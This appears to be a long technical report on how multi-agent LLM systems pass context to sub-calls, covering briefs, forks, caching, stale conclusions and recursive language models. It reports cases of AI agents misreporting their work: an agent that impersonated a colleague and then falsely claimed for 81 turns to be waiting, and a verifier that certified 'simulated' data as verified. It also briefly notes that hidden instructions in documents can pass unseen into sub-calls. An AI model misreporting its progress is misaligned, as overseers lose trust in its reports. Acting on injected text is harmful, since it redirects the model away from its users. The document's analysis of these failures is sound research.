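| Sibling blindness: children can't see each other's choices | The bird and the background | No, because the children make those choices after the copy |
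| Unnoticed gap: the child can't tell that anything is missing, so it doesn't ask | The search on the 2021 chip crisis | Only where the copy happens to fill the gap |

Even a brief for a small task can omit something the sub-call needs. Some coding tools have had a large model describe one change to one file in words and a smaller, faster model apply it. Yan says that when users complain of botched edits, the cause is often that the large model left out an important detail.

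Yan's explanation is that delegating well requires keeping track of what the other party knows, what they don't understand and what they need to hear. Engineers do this when they work with a colleague, but Yan thinks language models are still poor at it.

Failures of delegating agents tend to trace back to the parent. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) examined four systems that used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the parent, and sorted their failures by hand into planning or routing errors by the parent and tool errors by the child. Parent errors dominated in all four, reaching 79% of failures in a system that retrieved documents for complex questions. But these errors include much more than leaving facts out of briefs. Failing to reconcile conflicting reports counts as a parent error, and so may a failed attempt by the parent to repair a child's mistake.

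Sub-calls duplicate work and produce conflicting work because they cannot see what their siblings are doing. Duplication is easier to prevent, since the parent divides the job and can write the boundaries into each brief. To prevent conflicts, it would have to identify in advance every choice that affects more than one child. Yan observed in 2025 that the designers of Claude Code and OpenCode, another coding agent, steered their subagents towards read-only jobs, which involve few choices that could conflict. But read-only children can still return contradictory reports, and the parent then has to choose between them without having read the source material.

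A gap the child doesn't notice is harder to repair than either of the others, because a child whose task looks complete has no reason to ask or search. The subagent that researched 2021 found plenty of material on a real chip shortage, so the job appeared to be going well from the context it had.

Missing context is harder to notice when software fills the gap with default values. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies problems that developers reported in open-source projects. One category is context loss, in which task constraints or user instructions fail to reach the next agent. The agents then often fall back on defaults. One developer complained that agents kept using the placeholder web address example.com instead of the intended site. A blank field might have stopped them, but the placeholder looked like a valid address.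 These reports come from users of open-source software, so they are a useful check on vendors' accounts. They can't show how common the problem is, because people report only the failures they notice.

Yan writes that agents lack the skill of knowing when to escalate, which means recognising when a decision is no longer theirs to make. Asking can also fail. In a simulated software company, an agent had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this run to show how one unchecked belief can waste all the work that follows.

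### How often it happens

The best-known attempt to count such failures is MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They worked with six expert annotators on seven multi-agent frameworks, and the October 2025 version covers 1,642 logs. Three of its failure types are close to the problems that the companies describe:

| Type of failure | Share of all failures |
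|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Withholding information from another agent | 0.85% |

Together they make up about 23% of the failures the study found, not 23% of runs. Failing to ask for clarification was eight times as common as withholding information. That fits the idea that unnoticed gaps matter a lot, but the labels don't match the three mechanisms closely. "Repeating steps" includes a single agent repeating its own work, so it overstates duplication between siblings. "Withholding information" probably understates omission, because when a brief leaves out a fact, the log may show only that the child went off task, which MAST counts separately.

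Wang and colleagues tried to go beyond such labels by looking for where each error began. They had Anthropic's Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs, most of them from two older systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In ten of the runs, the manager had passed its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents that answered never received the actual question. All ten came from CaptainAgent and made up about a sixth of the 59 failures examined from that system.

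In six of those ten runs, Claude also recorded a failure to ask for clarification, and in eight it recorded incorrect verification, in which a check approves something it should have rejected. A verifier that receives the same garbled task as the workers can only check their work against that task. To catch the error, it would need the user's original words, which take few tokens to pass on. Copying the request to every child would have exposed this kind of mistake, though it won't coordinate the children making the bird and the background.

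Another of their findings suggests that missing context does not explain every failure. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 41 of those, the evidence was in some agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on regardless. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Giving an agent more context would not have helped if it ignored the evidence it already had. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern among agents that debate each other. In a sample of successful debates, 91% also contained errors, and the failed debates differed mainly in not recovering from them.

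The figures from Wang and colleagues warrant some caution. No human annotators checked a sample of Claude's records, although in runs with an existing human label for where the error began, Claude's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The study also includes only failures, so it can't show how often delegation goes wrong, and the systems it covers are considerably weaker than those of late 2026.

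### What better briefs repaired

Several of these failures went away or became rarer when builders wrote better instructions. Setting boundaries in the brief addresses duplicated searches, and an explicit instruction to run every test addresses verifiers that skip tests. Wang and colleagues judged that a task contract, which fixes the goal and the rules at the start, would have applied to 64 of their 95 failures. They based this estimate on reading logs and didn't rerun any agent with such a contract.

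Builders can fix only the failures they see, and a small test set can miss rare ones. Anthropic began testing its research system with about 20 queries, reasoning that early changes have large effects, such as a rise in success from 30% to 80%. On 20 queries, that is a rise from 6 successes to 16, which is easy to notice. But an omission that spoils one job in 50 has only about a one-in-three chance of appearing even once in 20 queries. Leaving out the rule about `billing/` is an omission of this rarer kind, and a template with four headings doesn't remind the parent to include it.

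Cognition has since changed its position, saying in April 2026 that it had built a few specific multi-agent flows into Devin. According to a summary of Cognition's account by the software company ZenML, these include hierarchies of agents that work for a week on tasks spanning several sets of code changes. Cognition still finds it difficult to train models to communicate and delegate well. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace the elaborate prompts that many such systems relied on. For short briefs, training would have to teach the parent to work out what its child doesn't know, and the child to stop and ask when a plausible task can be read in two ways.

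## Sub-calls that inherit the parent's whole context

With a fork, the parent doesn't have to work out what information its child lacks. Providers can reuse most of the computation, even when every child receives a copy of an hour of history. A bigger concern than the extra computation is that the child also receives the parent's failed attempts and abandoned conclusions.

### Reusing the parent's computation

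A language model retains nothing between requests, so an agent such as Claude Code has to resend its full context at every step. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains how the provider avoids reprocessing all of it. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for recently processed text. These results depend only on what came earlier in the text, so the next request can reuse them up to the first word that differs from the stored text. The model must reprocess everything from that word onwards.

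Forks can reuse the parent's stored results because their contexts begin with the parent's. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes how the coding agent Qwen Code builds them. Qwen Code copies the parent's system prompt, tool definitions and conversation byte for byte, then adds placeholder results for any unfinished tool calls and an instruction for that fork. Three forks started together differ only in that instruction, and they run in the background while the parent continues. Qwen Code uses a tag in the copied history to recognise forks and stop them from forking again.

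Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothAgent*, give a formula for the work of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the tokens before it. If a request adds q new tokens to P tokens with stored results, the number of token pairs to process is

qP + q(q + 1)/2

For a fork that adds 1,000 tokens to an inherited 100,000, this comes to about 100 million pairs. Processing all 101,000 tokens from the beginning would take 5.1 billion. A fresh child with a context of 6,000 tokens needs 18 million, so even with the cache, the fork processes more than five times as many pairs.

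According to finisky's blog post *How Forked Sub-Agents Share Prompt Cache for 90% Savings*, Anthropic discounts reused text by 90%. At that rate, starting three forks of a parent with 100,000 tokens costs as much as 30,000 full-price input tokens, instead of 300,000. But each fork rereads its copy at every step, so over 20 steps the inherited text alone costs the equivalent of 200,000 tokens per fork. A fresh child that starts with 5,000 tokens is charged full price for them once and a tenth of the price 19 times, which comes to the equivalent of 14,500 tokens. The fork's inherited text therefore costs about 14 times as much as the fresh child's starting text, leaving aside whatever each child reads for itself.

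A fork that runs on a smaller, cheaper model than its parent loses the caching discount, because each model has its own cache. LangChain warns about this in the documentation for its own fork option. In Claude Code, a fork's cached text expires by default after five minutes without use. The history must also match the cached text exactly, so deleting one stale conclusion near the top makes the model reprocess everything below it, which gives builders a financial reason to copy the history unedited.

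A fresh child has to wait while the model processes its new context. Pan and colleagues shortened this wait by preparing the child's context while the parent was still writing the brief. Preparing contexts in advance cut the longest waits for a first token by about 62% on average across four ways of changing an agent's context, including starting a subagent.

### Branch and return

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, built an agent with two special tools, `branch` and `return`. With `branch`, the agent writes a prompt for a subtask and starts on it with the main thread still in its context. With `return`, it writes a message about the outcome. The software then deletes the steps taken inside the branch, adds the message to the main thread, and rolls the cache back to the point where the branch began, so the main thread can resume without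 reprocessing the earlier context.

An ordinary agent chooses its next action based on the question and its complete history. The folding agent instead uses a history without the inner steps of finished branches. If one branch covered steps 2 to 4 and another covered steps 5 to 8, the agent's context at step 11 contains steps 1, 9 and 10 in full, but only the opening call and closing message of each branch.

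Branches run one at a time and can't open branches of their own, so each one's context includes what the earlier ones reported. Yan prefers this arrangement to avoid mismatched birds and backgrounds.

Sun and colleagues found that an agent with this ability didn't automatically use it well. It did bulky work in the main thread, and it often finished a subtask inside a branch and then carried on with the rest of the job there instead of returning. A child with a short brief is less likely to carry on like this, because it doesn't know what the rest of the job is. To fix both problems, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers and penalised heavy use of the main thread, failed tool calls and work outside the branch's subtask. On coding tasks, the share of branches that kept to their subtask rose from 47% to 75%.

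The team compared several ways of managing the context of Seed-OSS-36B, a model with 36 billion parameters. BrowseComp-Plus tests whether a model can find hard-to-find facts in a fixed collection of documents, and SWE-Bench Verified tests whether it can repair real software.

| Agent | Context limit | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 327,000 tokens | 47.8% | 55.2% |
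| Folding agent, untrained | 32,000 tokens | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Agent that summarises when full, trained | 32,000 tokens | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Single agent, trained | 327,000 tokens | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Folding agent, trained | 32,000 tokens | 62.0% | 58.0% |

After training, the folding agent beat the trained single agent on both tests with a tenth of the context, by 12 questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus but only 3 tasks out of 500 on SWE-Bench. Some of the gain in search probably comes from searching more, since the folding agent made 19 tool calls per question and the single agent made 10. The experiment also didn't test branches that started without the parent's context, so we can't tell how much the inherited context contributed.

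These conditions are also unusually favourable for a fork. After training, the main thread averaged about 8,000 tokens on BrowseComp-Plus, although the agent processed more than 100,000 in total. Each new branch therefore inherited a short history from which the software had already removed the clutter. A fork in an hour-old coding session does not inherit such a short, clean history.

Xia and colleagues also tried the branch-and-return scheme with other models, comparing it with six other ways of keeping the context small on three search tests. With Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters), branching was the best of the seven methods and raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.9%. With GLM-4.7 it was the worst, though its average accuracy of 57.5% was still higher than the 51.8% of an agent that kept its whole context. On the hardest test, branching cut the share of runs in which Qwen3.5 gave up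 or returned a doubtful wrong answer from 53% to 6%, but 30% of runs now reached the 100-turn limit without an answer.

### Irrelevant text and contradictory text

Most of a parent's history is irrelevant to any one child's task. Whether the irrelevant text matters depends on what it contains, and research since 2025 has begun to separate the effects of its content from those of its length.

In the report that named context rot, Chroma asked models to find the best writing advice someone had received from a college classmate. The researchers hid the answer in a long text along with near misses, such as advice from a professor. One near miss was advice the speaker had once thought the best, "but not anymore", which is a small example of stale state. Even a single near miss lowered accuracy, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while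 GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, held the length fixed and changed only the filler. The models had to recall a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". In attention, each token has a weight, and the evidence receives its weight as a share of the total:

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + Σ e^(sⱼ))

Here s* is the attention score of the evidence and the sⱼ are the scores of everything else. As an invented example, suppose the evidence has a weight of 100 and each of 1,000 unrelated tokens has a weight of 0.01. The evidence then gets 100/110, or 91%, of the attention. Adding a single near copy with a weight of 100 cuts the evidence's share to 48%.

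Liu's measurements are consistent with this. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of unrelated filler, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Nearly all of the drop came from sentences that gave a different code for the same word. Across five small models, the share of attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while length explained at most 8%.

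That fall exaggerates the models' weakness because nothing in the task marks which code is correct. Even a perfect reader who found two codes for the river would have to guess, and would be right half the time. In copied history, by contrast, the order usually shows which conclusion came later. Liu's result on unrelated filler doesn't have this problem, though it covers only simple retrieval. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's score from 59% to 36%, while ordinary filler lowered it by less than two points.

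Larger models also seem to tolerate unrelated text. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of reasoning puzzles with other puzzles that had no solutions attached. Lengthening the prompts from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 2.2 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.6, and neither drop was statistically significant. But the test couldn't detect any loss that occurs before 99,000 tokens, because it included no shorter prompts.

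These results suggest that length alone harms a fork less than Chroma's headline finding implied. But unlike random padding, a parent's history can contain text that closely resembles what the child needs, and some of that text is wrong. A coding agent, for example, may have read three versions of the same file, tried two fixes that failed and written down a guess about the cause.

### Groceries and dining

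*The Delegation Danger Band*, published in October 2026 by Hu and Ramachandran of PayPal, is the most direct test of how stale conclusions affect a sub-call. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions with four possible answers.

One question lists purchases: groceries for $40 and $30, and dining for $50, $25 and $40. The child has to name the category with the highest total. Groceries come to $70 and dining to $115, so the answer is dining. A parent that did the sum before the last two restaurant bills arrived would have put groceries first, and corrected itself later. The experiment gives the child different parts of this history:

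| Policy | What the child reads |
|---|---|
| Fresh start | The purchases |
| Curated handoff | The purchases and the current note, "Dining leads" |
| Fork | The purchases, the current note and 1 to 32 copies of the stale note, "Groceries is highest" |

The purchases alone always contain enough information to find the answer, so if a fork does worse than a fresh start, the stale notes must be the cause. Hu and Ramachandran kept only tasks on which the four models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 40% and 90% from a fresh start, so that a note could noticeably raise or lower the score. Two kinds of task met this condition, adding up totals and counting.

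They split the effect of forking into two parts:

- The reuse benefit is accuracy with a curated handoff minus accuracy with a fresh start. It measures what the child gains from the parent's correct conclusion.
- The stale penalty is accuracy with a curated handoff minus accuracy with a fork. It measures what the child loses to the stale copies.

The net effect is the reuse benefit minus the stale penalty, which equals accuracy with a fork minus accuracy with a fresh start. With 32 stale copies, the results for the models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters are

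Qwen3-1.7B: 0.308 − 0.498 = −0.19

Qwen3-8B: 0.148 − 0.017 = +0.13

| Model | Accuracy from a fresh start | Reuse benefit | Stale penalty | Net effect of forking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.66 | 0.308 | 0.498 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.82 | 0.183 | 0.032 | +0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 | 0.148 | 0.017 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

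Forking therefore lowered the 1.7B model's score from 66% to 47% and raised the 8B model's from 85% to 98%. The smallest model also followed stale notes, but its gains from the current note offset its losses. The "danger band" is the range in between, where a model does well enough on its own that stale notes can lower its score, and it still follows them.

The harm depended on repetition. With one stale copy, the 1.7B model still did 24 points better than from a fresh start, because the current note helped more than the stale one hurt. The net effect turned negative at eight copies and became statistically significant at 32. When neutral text of the same length replaced the stale copies, the 1.7B model did 33 points better than from a fresh start, so length wasn't responsible for the harm.

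You can't tell from a model's score on a task whether forking will hurt its performance. On counting problems that the 1.7B model solved 70% of the time from a fresh start, forking lowered its score by 12 points. The 8B model gained 27 points from forking on harder problems, where its own score was 71%. Larger size doesn't guarantee that forking is harmless either, since Llama-3.1-8B, from another family, lost 14 points on a difficult version of the adding task.

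With 32 stale copies, accuracy across the four models up to 8B averaged 0.715 for a fresh start, 0.737 for a fork and 0.948 for a curated handoff. Hu and Ramachandran also tried a rule that forks only models that score above 0.74 from a fresh start. It reached 0.785 on these tasks, but on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it scored 5.4 points lower than always forking. Even choosing the better of fork and fresh start for each question with hindsight gave only 0.834.

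The curated handoff had an unfair advantage, because the researchers supplied a note with the correct conclusion and left out the stale one. A real selector would have to identify which conclusion was current, so 0.948 is an upper limit on what selection can achieve here.

### A fork taken before the correction

The larger models stopped resisting the stale note when the researchers removed the current one. With the purchases and 32 copies of the stale note, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.06, and the 4B model's from 0.85 to 0.10. Both could still have added up the purchases. They had apparently been comparing the two notes, and with only the stale one left, they followed it.

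The timing of a fork therefore matters. In the shop example, if the parent forks after correcting its mistake about the order database, the child receives both the wrong conclusion and the correction. If the parent forks earlier, the child receives only the wrong conclusion, with nothing marking it as stale. A selector that passed on the wrong note would cause the same problem. A fresh child would have to check the database itself.

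Hu and Ramachandran also ran a live fork, because their prewritten notes might not resemble what a real parent writes. A parent model saw some of the purchases, wrote a note with running totals, then received the remaining purchases and wrote a correction. The child was the same model and inherited both notes, with up to 32 copies of the first. The 1.7B model lost 17 points with one copy and 43 with 32. The 4B and 8B models showed no significant change.

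The 1.7B parent reached the stale conclusion and then corrected it in only half of the 60 cases. In cases where the parent did both, the 1.7B model lost 26 points with 32 copies, while the 4B and 8B models gained 13 and 14. The results depended heavily on how authoritative the stale note looked. When the parent instead passed on a brief remark without totals, forking made no net difference to any model.

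### Small models, repeated notes and real questions

Coding agents run on far larger models than these. The Qwen3 models also had to answer in at most 40 tokens with their reasoning mode off, which left no room to write out a sum. Turning reasoning on didn't help the 1.7B model, which lost 17 points with it and 15 without it on a smaller set of 40 scenarios. Hu and Ramachandran didn't report that test for the larger models, so it's unclear whether an 8B model that was free to reason would still follow an uncorrected note.

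An agent that restates its plan at every step might produce thirty-two copies of it, but a conclusion that the parent wrote down once and corrected ten minutes later would not appear that many times.

The order of the notes also mattered. In the main results, the stale copies came after the current note. When the researchers put them first, the 1.7B model gained 14 points instead of losing 15. A plain copy of a conversation has the safer order, since a correction comes after the mistake. Hu and Ramachandran reply that they are modelling a parent that keeps a running summary and passes on the latest version, which may still contain an old conclusion. That risk is realistic for systems that summarise, but the result is a poor guide to forks that copy the conversation in order.

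Forking caused no significant net harm to any model at the default difficulty on MuSiQue or on HotpotQA, another set of questions about real documents. HotpotQA answers usually appear word for word in a paragraph, so the child has little reason to rely on a note instead of checking the text. The smaller models already scored so low on MuSiQue that their accuracy had little room to fall. Curation still beat forking by 10.4 points on MuSiQue and 6.8 on HotpotQA.

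## Selected context: written handoffs, references and fetching on demand

The researchers in the PayPal experiment knew in advance which conclusion was current, but a working system's selector doesn't have that information and can leave out something the child needs. The designs between a fresh start and a fork differ in who selects the child's context and whether anyone can still retrieve what a bad selection left out.

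### A parent that selects for each child

The parent in AOrchestra can only delegate or give the final answer. It can't open a file or run a search, so its only information about the work comes from its children's reports. It fills each child's context field with the earlier findings it selects as relevant.

Ruan and colleagues tested the context field on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. They kept the children's model, tools and system prompt the same and changed only this field. They left it empty, copied in the parent's whole context, or let the parent choose what to include. They report average accuracies of 86%, 84% and 96%, but these averages don't match their own percentages for GAIA's three difficulty levels. Those percentages fit 19, 27 and 4 questions, which gives these numbers of correct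 answers:

| Context field | Level 1 (of 19) | Level 2 (of 27) | Level 3 (of 4) | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) |
| Parent's whole context | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) |
| Parent's selection | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) |

By this count, selection wins by four questions and the other two versions tie. A gap of four questions in 50 can easily arise by chance. The test was also relatively easy for the full copy, because the parent delegates at most ten times and reads only reports, so its history is much shorter than that of an hour-old coding session.

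A child that receives a poor selection can't look anything up in the parent's history. It can repeat a search with its own tools, and if the child fails, the parent reads its error messages and can delegate again. That works for a missing web address, which causes a visible failure, but the child that edits `billing/` would report success, so the parent would see no error to correct.

The quality of the selection depends on the parent. On all 165 GAIA questions, the system scored 80% with Gemini 3 Flash as both parent and child. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the parent and the same children, it scored 57%, compared with 49% for Gemini 3 Flash working alone in a simple loop. Training Qwen3-8B on examples of good delegation raised the score to 68%. These scores reflect everything the parent does, including how it splits the task, so they don't isolate how well it chooses context.

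### Declaring what the caller keeps

A parent can also delegate too much of its task. It might pass the whole task to a child in almost the same words, and the child might do the same, creating a chain of agents in which none of them does any work.

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a rule that prevents a child from delegating its entire task. LCM stands for Lossless Context Management, the memory system of their coding agent Volt. To start a child of its own, a child must fill in two fields: the part of the work it is handing over, and the work it will still do itself. If it can't name anything it will keep, the software rejects the call and returns an instruction to do the work directly.

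Suppose a job has 12 indivisible pieces and every level keeps at least one for itself. The second level then receives at most 11 and the third at most 10, so the chain ends after at most 12 levels. Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that their system needs no fixed limit on depth, and they saw no runaway delegation in their tests.

This argument holds only if the declarations, which a model writes, are true. A child that keeps only "check the result" has named some work of its own while passing on the whole job. The rule also doesn't apply to the root agent, to read-only explorers (which can't start children) or to batches of parallel tasks. Ehrlich and Blackman exempt parallel tasks because splitting work among siblings doesn't create a chain, but a chain could still form if one sibling received nearly all the work and then split it the same way.

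The rule limits the size of the child's job but doesn't affect how much the child reads. Still, to fill in the two fields, the caller has to work out the kind of boundary that Anthropic's early briefs on the chip shortage lacked.

### Searching a stored history

LCM also lets a child fetch context that nobody selected for it. The system saves every message of a session word for word in a database. As the conversation grows, summaries replace the older messages in the agent's context, and each summary has an identifier that links to the originals. A child can search the full history for a pattern or expand a summary into the original messages. The main agent can search too, but to expand a summary it must send a child to read the originals and report back, so that old messages don't fill its own context.

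A search for "billing" would therefore find the shop user's rule even if a summary had dropped it, provided the child thought to search. Ehrlich and Blackman note that a pattern search helps only an agent that already knows which words to look for, and they intend their summaries to give the agent an overview to start from. They say they can't guarantee that an agent will retrieve the earlier messages it needs, although they do guarantee that every earlier message is within its reach.

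Their benchmark results are weak evidence about this kind of fetching. They used OOLONG, a set of questions whose answers depend on almost every line of a long list. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, with the same models available to both. Claude Code was slightly ahead on inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt led from 32,000 upwards. These scores exclude tasks on which a model recognised the test data, and including them cuts Volt's lead from 4.5 points to 2.3. Ehrlich and Blackman credit the lead to a tool called LLM-Map, which runs the same prompt on every item in a file, with a separate model call for each. Each call starts fresh with a tiny, fully specified task and doesn't need to search a history.

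In *LLM-as-Code* (2026), a program, rather than a model, selects the context for each call. It records which call started which, and gives each call the full context of every call above it in the tree. When a child finishes, its parent keeps only a one-line summary of its work. If A calls B, and B calls first C and then D, D gets the full context of A and B and one line about C. As with a fork, the child in the shop example would inherit both the user's rule and the stale conclusion. If the line about C omits something D needs, D can't see it, although the software keeps the full record for debugging.

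### Reading a document through code

In all these designs, some model has read the text before a child receives part of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, remove that step. A recursive language model, or RLM, works on an input that may be far longer than any model's context:

1. The software loads the whole input into a variable in a Python session.
2. The root call, at the top of the call tree, receives only a description of the variable, such as its length, its opening characters and how to access it.
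3. The root writes code, for example to print the first page or search for a keyword, and sees a shortened version of the output.
4. The code can also call a model on any piece of the input. A loop might cut the text into 100 pieces, put the same question to a sub-call about each one, and save the answers in a list.
5. The root continues until it stores a final answer in a designated variable.

The fourth step sets RLMs apart from most agents that delegate. An ordinary parent must write every brief, so it can start only a limited number of children. In an RLM, a three-line loop can start a sub-call for each of 1,000 lines, or for each of the 499,500 pairs of lines. The root's context fills slowly. If each turn adds at most c tokens to a context that holds K, the root has up to K/c turns. With GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens and an assumed 2,000 tokens a turn, the root has up to 136 turns,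 each of which can launch any number of sub-calls.

The root's code determines what text each sub-call receives. In the basic version, a sub-call is a single model call with no tools, so it can't fetch the next page. If the code cuts a contract in the middle of a clause, the sub-call that gets the second half has to answer without the first. The complete text is still in the variable, so the root can then split the text differently. Zhang and colleagues found that RLMs often recovered from a bad first split, although that split still affected the final score.

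This method could also help with the rule about `billing/`. If the variable held the parent's conversation, a loop could check every message with the question "Does this forbid any change?" That would probably find the user's sentence without anyone having to guess that billing was relevant to clocks, though someone would still have to think of running the loop.

### What the sub-calls add

Zhang and colleagues tested RLMs with GPT-5 as the root and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about codebases. Their version of BrowseComp-Plus provides 1,000 documents per question, 6 to 11 million tokens in total. OOLONG-Pairs is a harder version of OOLONG whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task in brackets.

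| System | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the input directly | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Agent that summarises when full | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 62.0 ($1.25) | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |
| RLM without sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
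| RLM with one level of sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM with up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On the first two tests, most of the gain came from keeping the input out of the root's context. An RLM without sub-calls did nearly as well as one with them. The coding agent OpenCode, which read the documents from a file, scored 94 on BrowseComp-Plus, higher than any RLM. Sub-calls helped a lot on the two OOLONG tests, where a model has to judge the meaning of every line. Without sub-calls, the root sorted the lines with keyword rules instead. OOLONG has only 50 tasks and OOLONG-Pairs only 20, so small gaps in those columns mean little.

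Costs varied widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues found that the median RLM run cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer cost far more. With two levels of sub-calls on OOLONG, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, launched thousands of sub-calls for basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning about cost to its instructions.

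An RLM's performance on long reasoning problems can depend heavily on how the root divides the work. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of LongCoT-mini, and an RLM built on it solved 50.6%. But the RLM did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone in mathematics (5.6% against 26.0%) and computer science (11.0% against 40.4%). When the researchers added hints on how to break the problems down, the RLM beat GPT-5.2 in every subject and solved 65.6% overall.

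### More levels, more errors

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced RLMs with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of sub-calls improved accuracy on complex reasoning. Adding a second level lowered accuracy, and so did using an RLM for simple retrieval. Running times rose steeply, from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds in one comparison.

The original results are mixed too. GPT-5 kept improving on OOLONG-Pairs up to three levels. Adding a second level lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48 to 26 but raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 44.7 to 68. Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's worse average at greater depth to its frequent syntax errors. Each extra level adds more calls that write code, so the model has more chances to make these errors.

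Ehrlich and Blackman object to letting the model write the loop. The model may write a script that splits the input well in one run and one that splits it badly in the next, and starting a Python session for every request slows down the many requests that would fit in an ordinary context. They compare model-written loops to GOTO, a programming command that lets a program jump anywhere and makes its behaviour hard to follow. In their system, the model supplies the prompt and the list of items, and fixed software handles the loop, the retries and the errors. They concede that this advantage may shrink as models get better at writing such code.

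### Unread data in HCH and in a Python variable

An RLM's root resembles a low-bandwidth overseer in HCH. It can pass its children a document by variable name without reading it, much as Christiano's node passes on the placeholder [x]. It can also combine their answers with code and return the result unread.

The two designs differ in how much each call may read. The root can print any part of the document, and it is told that a sub-call can read about 500,000 characters. At roughly one bit per letter, that is half a million bits, while Christiano felt fairly safe with 27. Nobody lists the possible inputs in advance and checks how the model responds to them. A hidden instruction in the document reaches a sub-call word for word. The sub-call can repeat it in its answer, and the root's code may then paste that answer into the next sub-call's prompt without the root seeing it. Zhang and colleagues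 describe guardrails for RLMs as "highly underexplored".

LLM-Map comes closer to Christiano's scheme in one respect, because the software checks each child's answer against a format the caller specifies. If the format allows only "yes" or "no", a child can send at most one bit to the caller, whatever it has read. Ehrlich and Blackman added the check to keep results consistent, and it doesn't limit what the child may read.

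### What isolated calls can compute

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) examines what a tree of isolated calls could compute in principle. Its model has two operations. A call pauses the parent and opens a new context containing only the child's question. A return deletes the child's context and adds only the child's answer to the parent's context. Children can make calls too, so the contexts form a stack, and the model reads only the top one.

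Their main theorem concerns the length of the longest single context, S(n), for an input of length n. Provided that S(n) is at least n,

TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

The left side is the set of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S(n). The right side is the set recursive models can solve with contexts of length about S(n) and no limit on depth or total work. A model that wrote every step into one context would need a context as long as the computation. With recursion, each context holds the input and a number of extra tokens proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps. For a trillion steps, that logarithm is about 40.

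In outline, a call finds, for example, what memory cell i contains after step t by making sub-calls with similar questions about step t − 1. The stack can therefore become as deep as the computation is long, and the same questions may recur many times unless the system stores the answers. This construction proves that every such problem has a suitable split, but it doesn't give a practical method, and a language model would still have to find the split.

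Two details of the theory are relevant to how much context a child needs. First, the theorem assumes that every context can hold the entire input. Yang and colleagues note that recursion doesn't shorten what a call has to read, so recursion doesn't help a model find a sentence hidden in a long document unless the model has some other way to retrieve it. Because of the same assumption, the theorem doesn't settle Christiano's question about whether nodes with a tiny fixed allowance could become arbitrarily capable. Second, some of the constructions work only if every child can see the original problem, so one variant of the model puts that problem at the start of each child's context. This is equivalent to copying the user's request into every brief.

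In the basic model, the parent alone selects the child's context. If the question is incomplete, the child can only report that in its answer, and the parent can then make another call.

Depth matters more in the theory than in Wang's experiments. In the theory, only recursion deeper than a single level of calls can do more than the best methods that use one context, such as repeated summarising.

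### What a model learns from text it doesn't need

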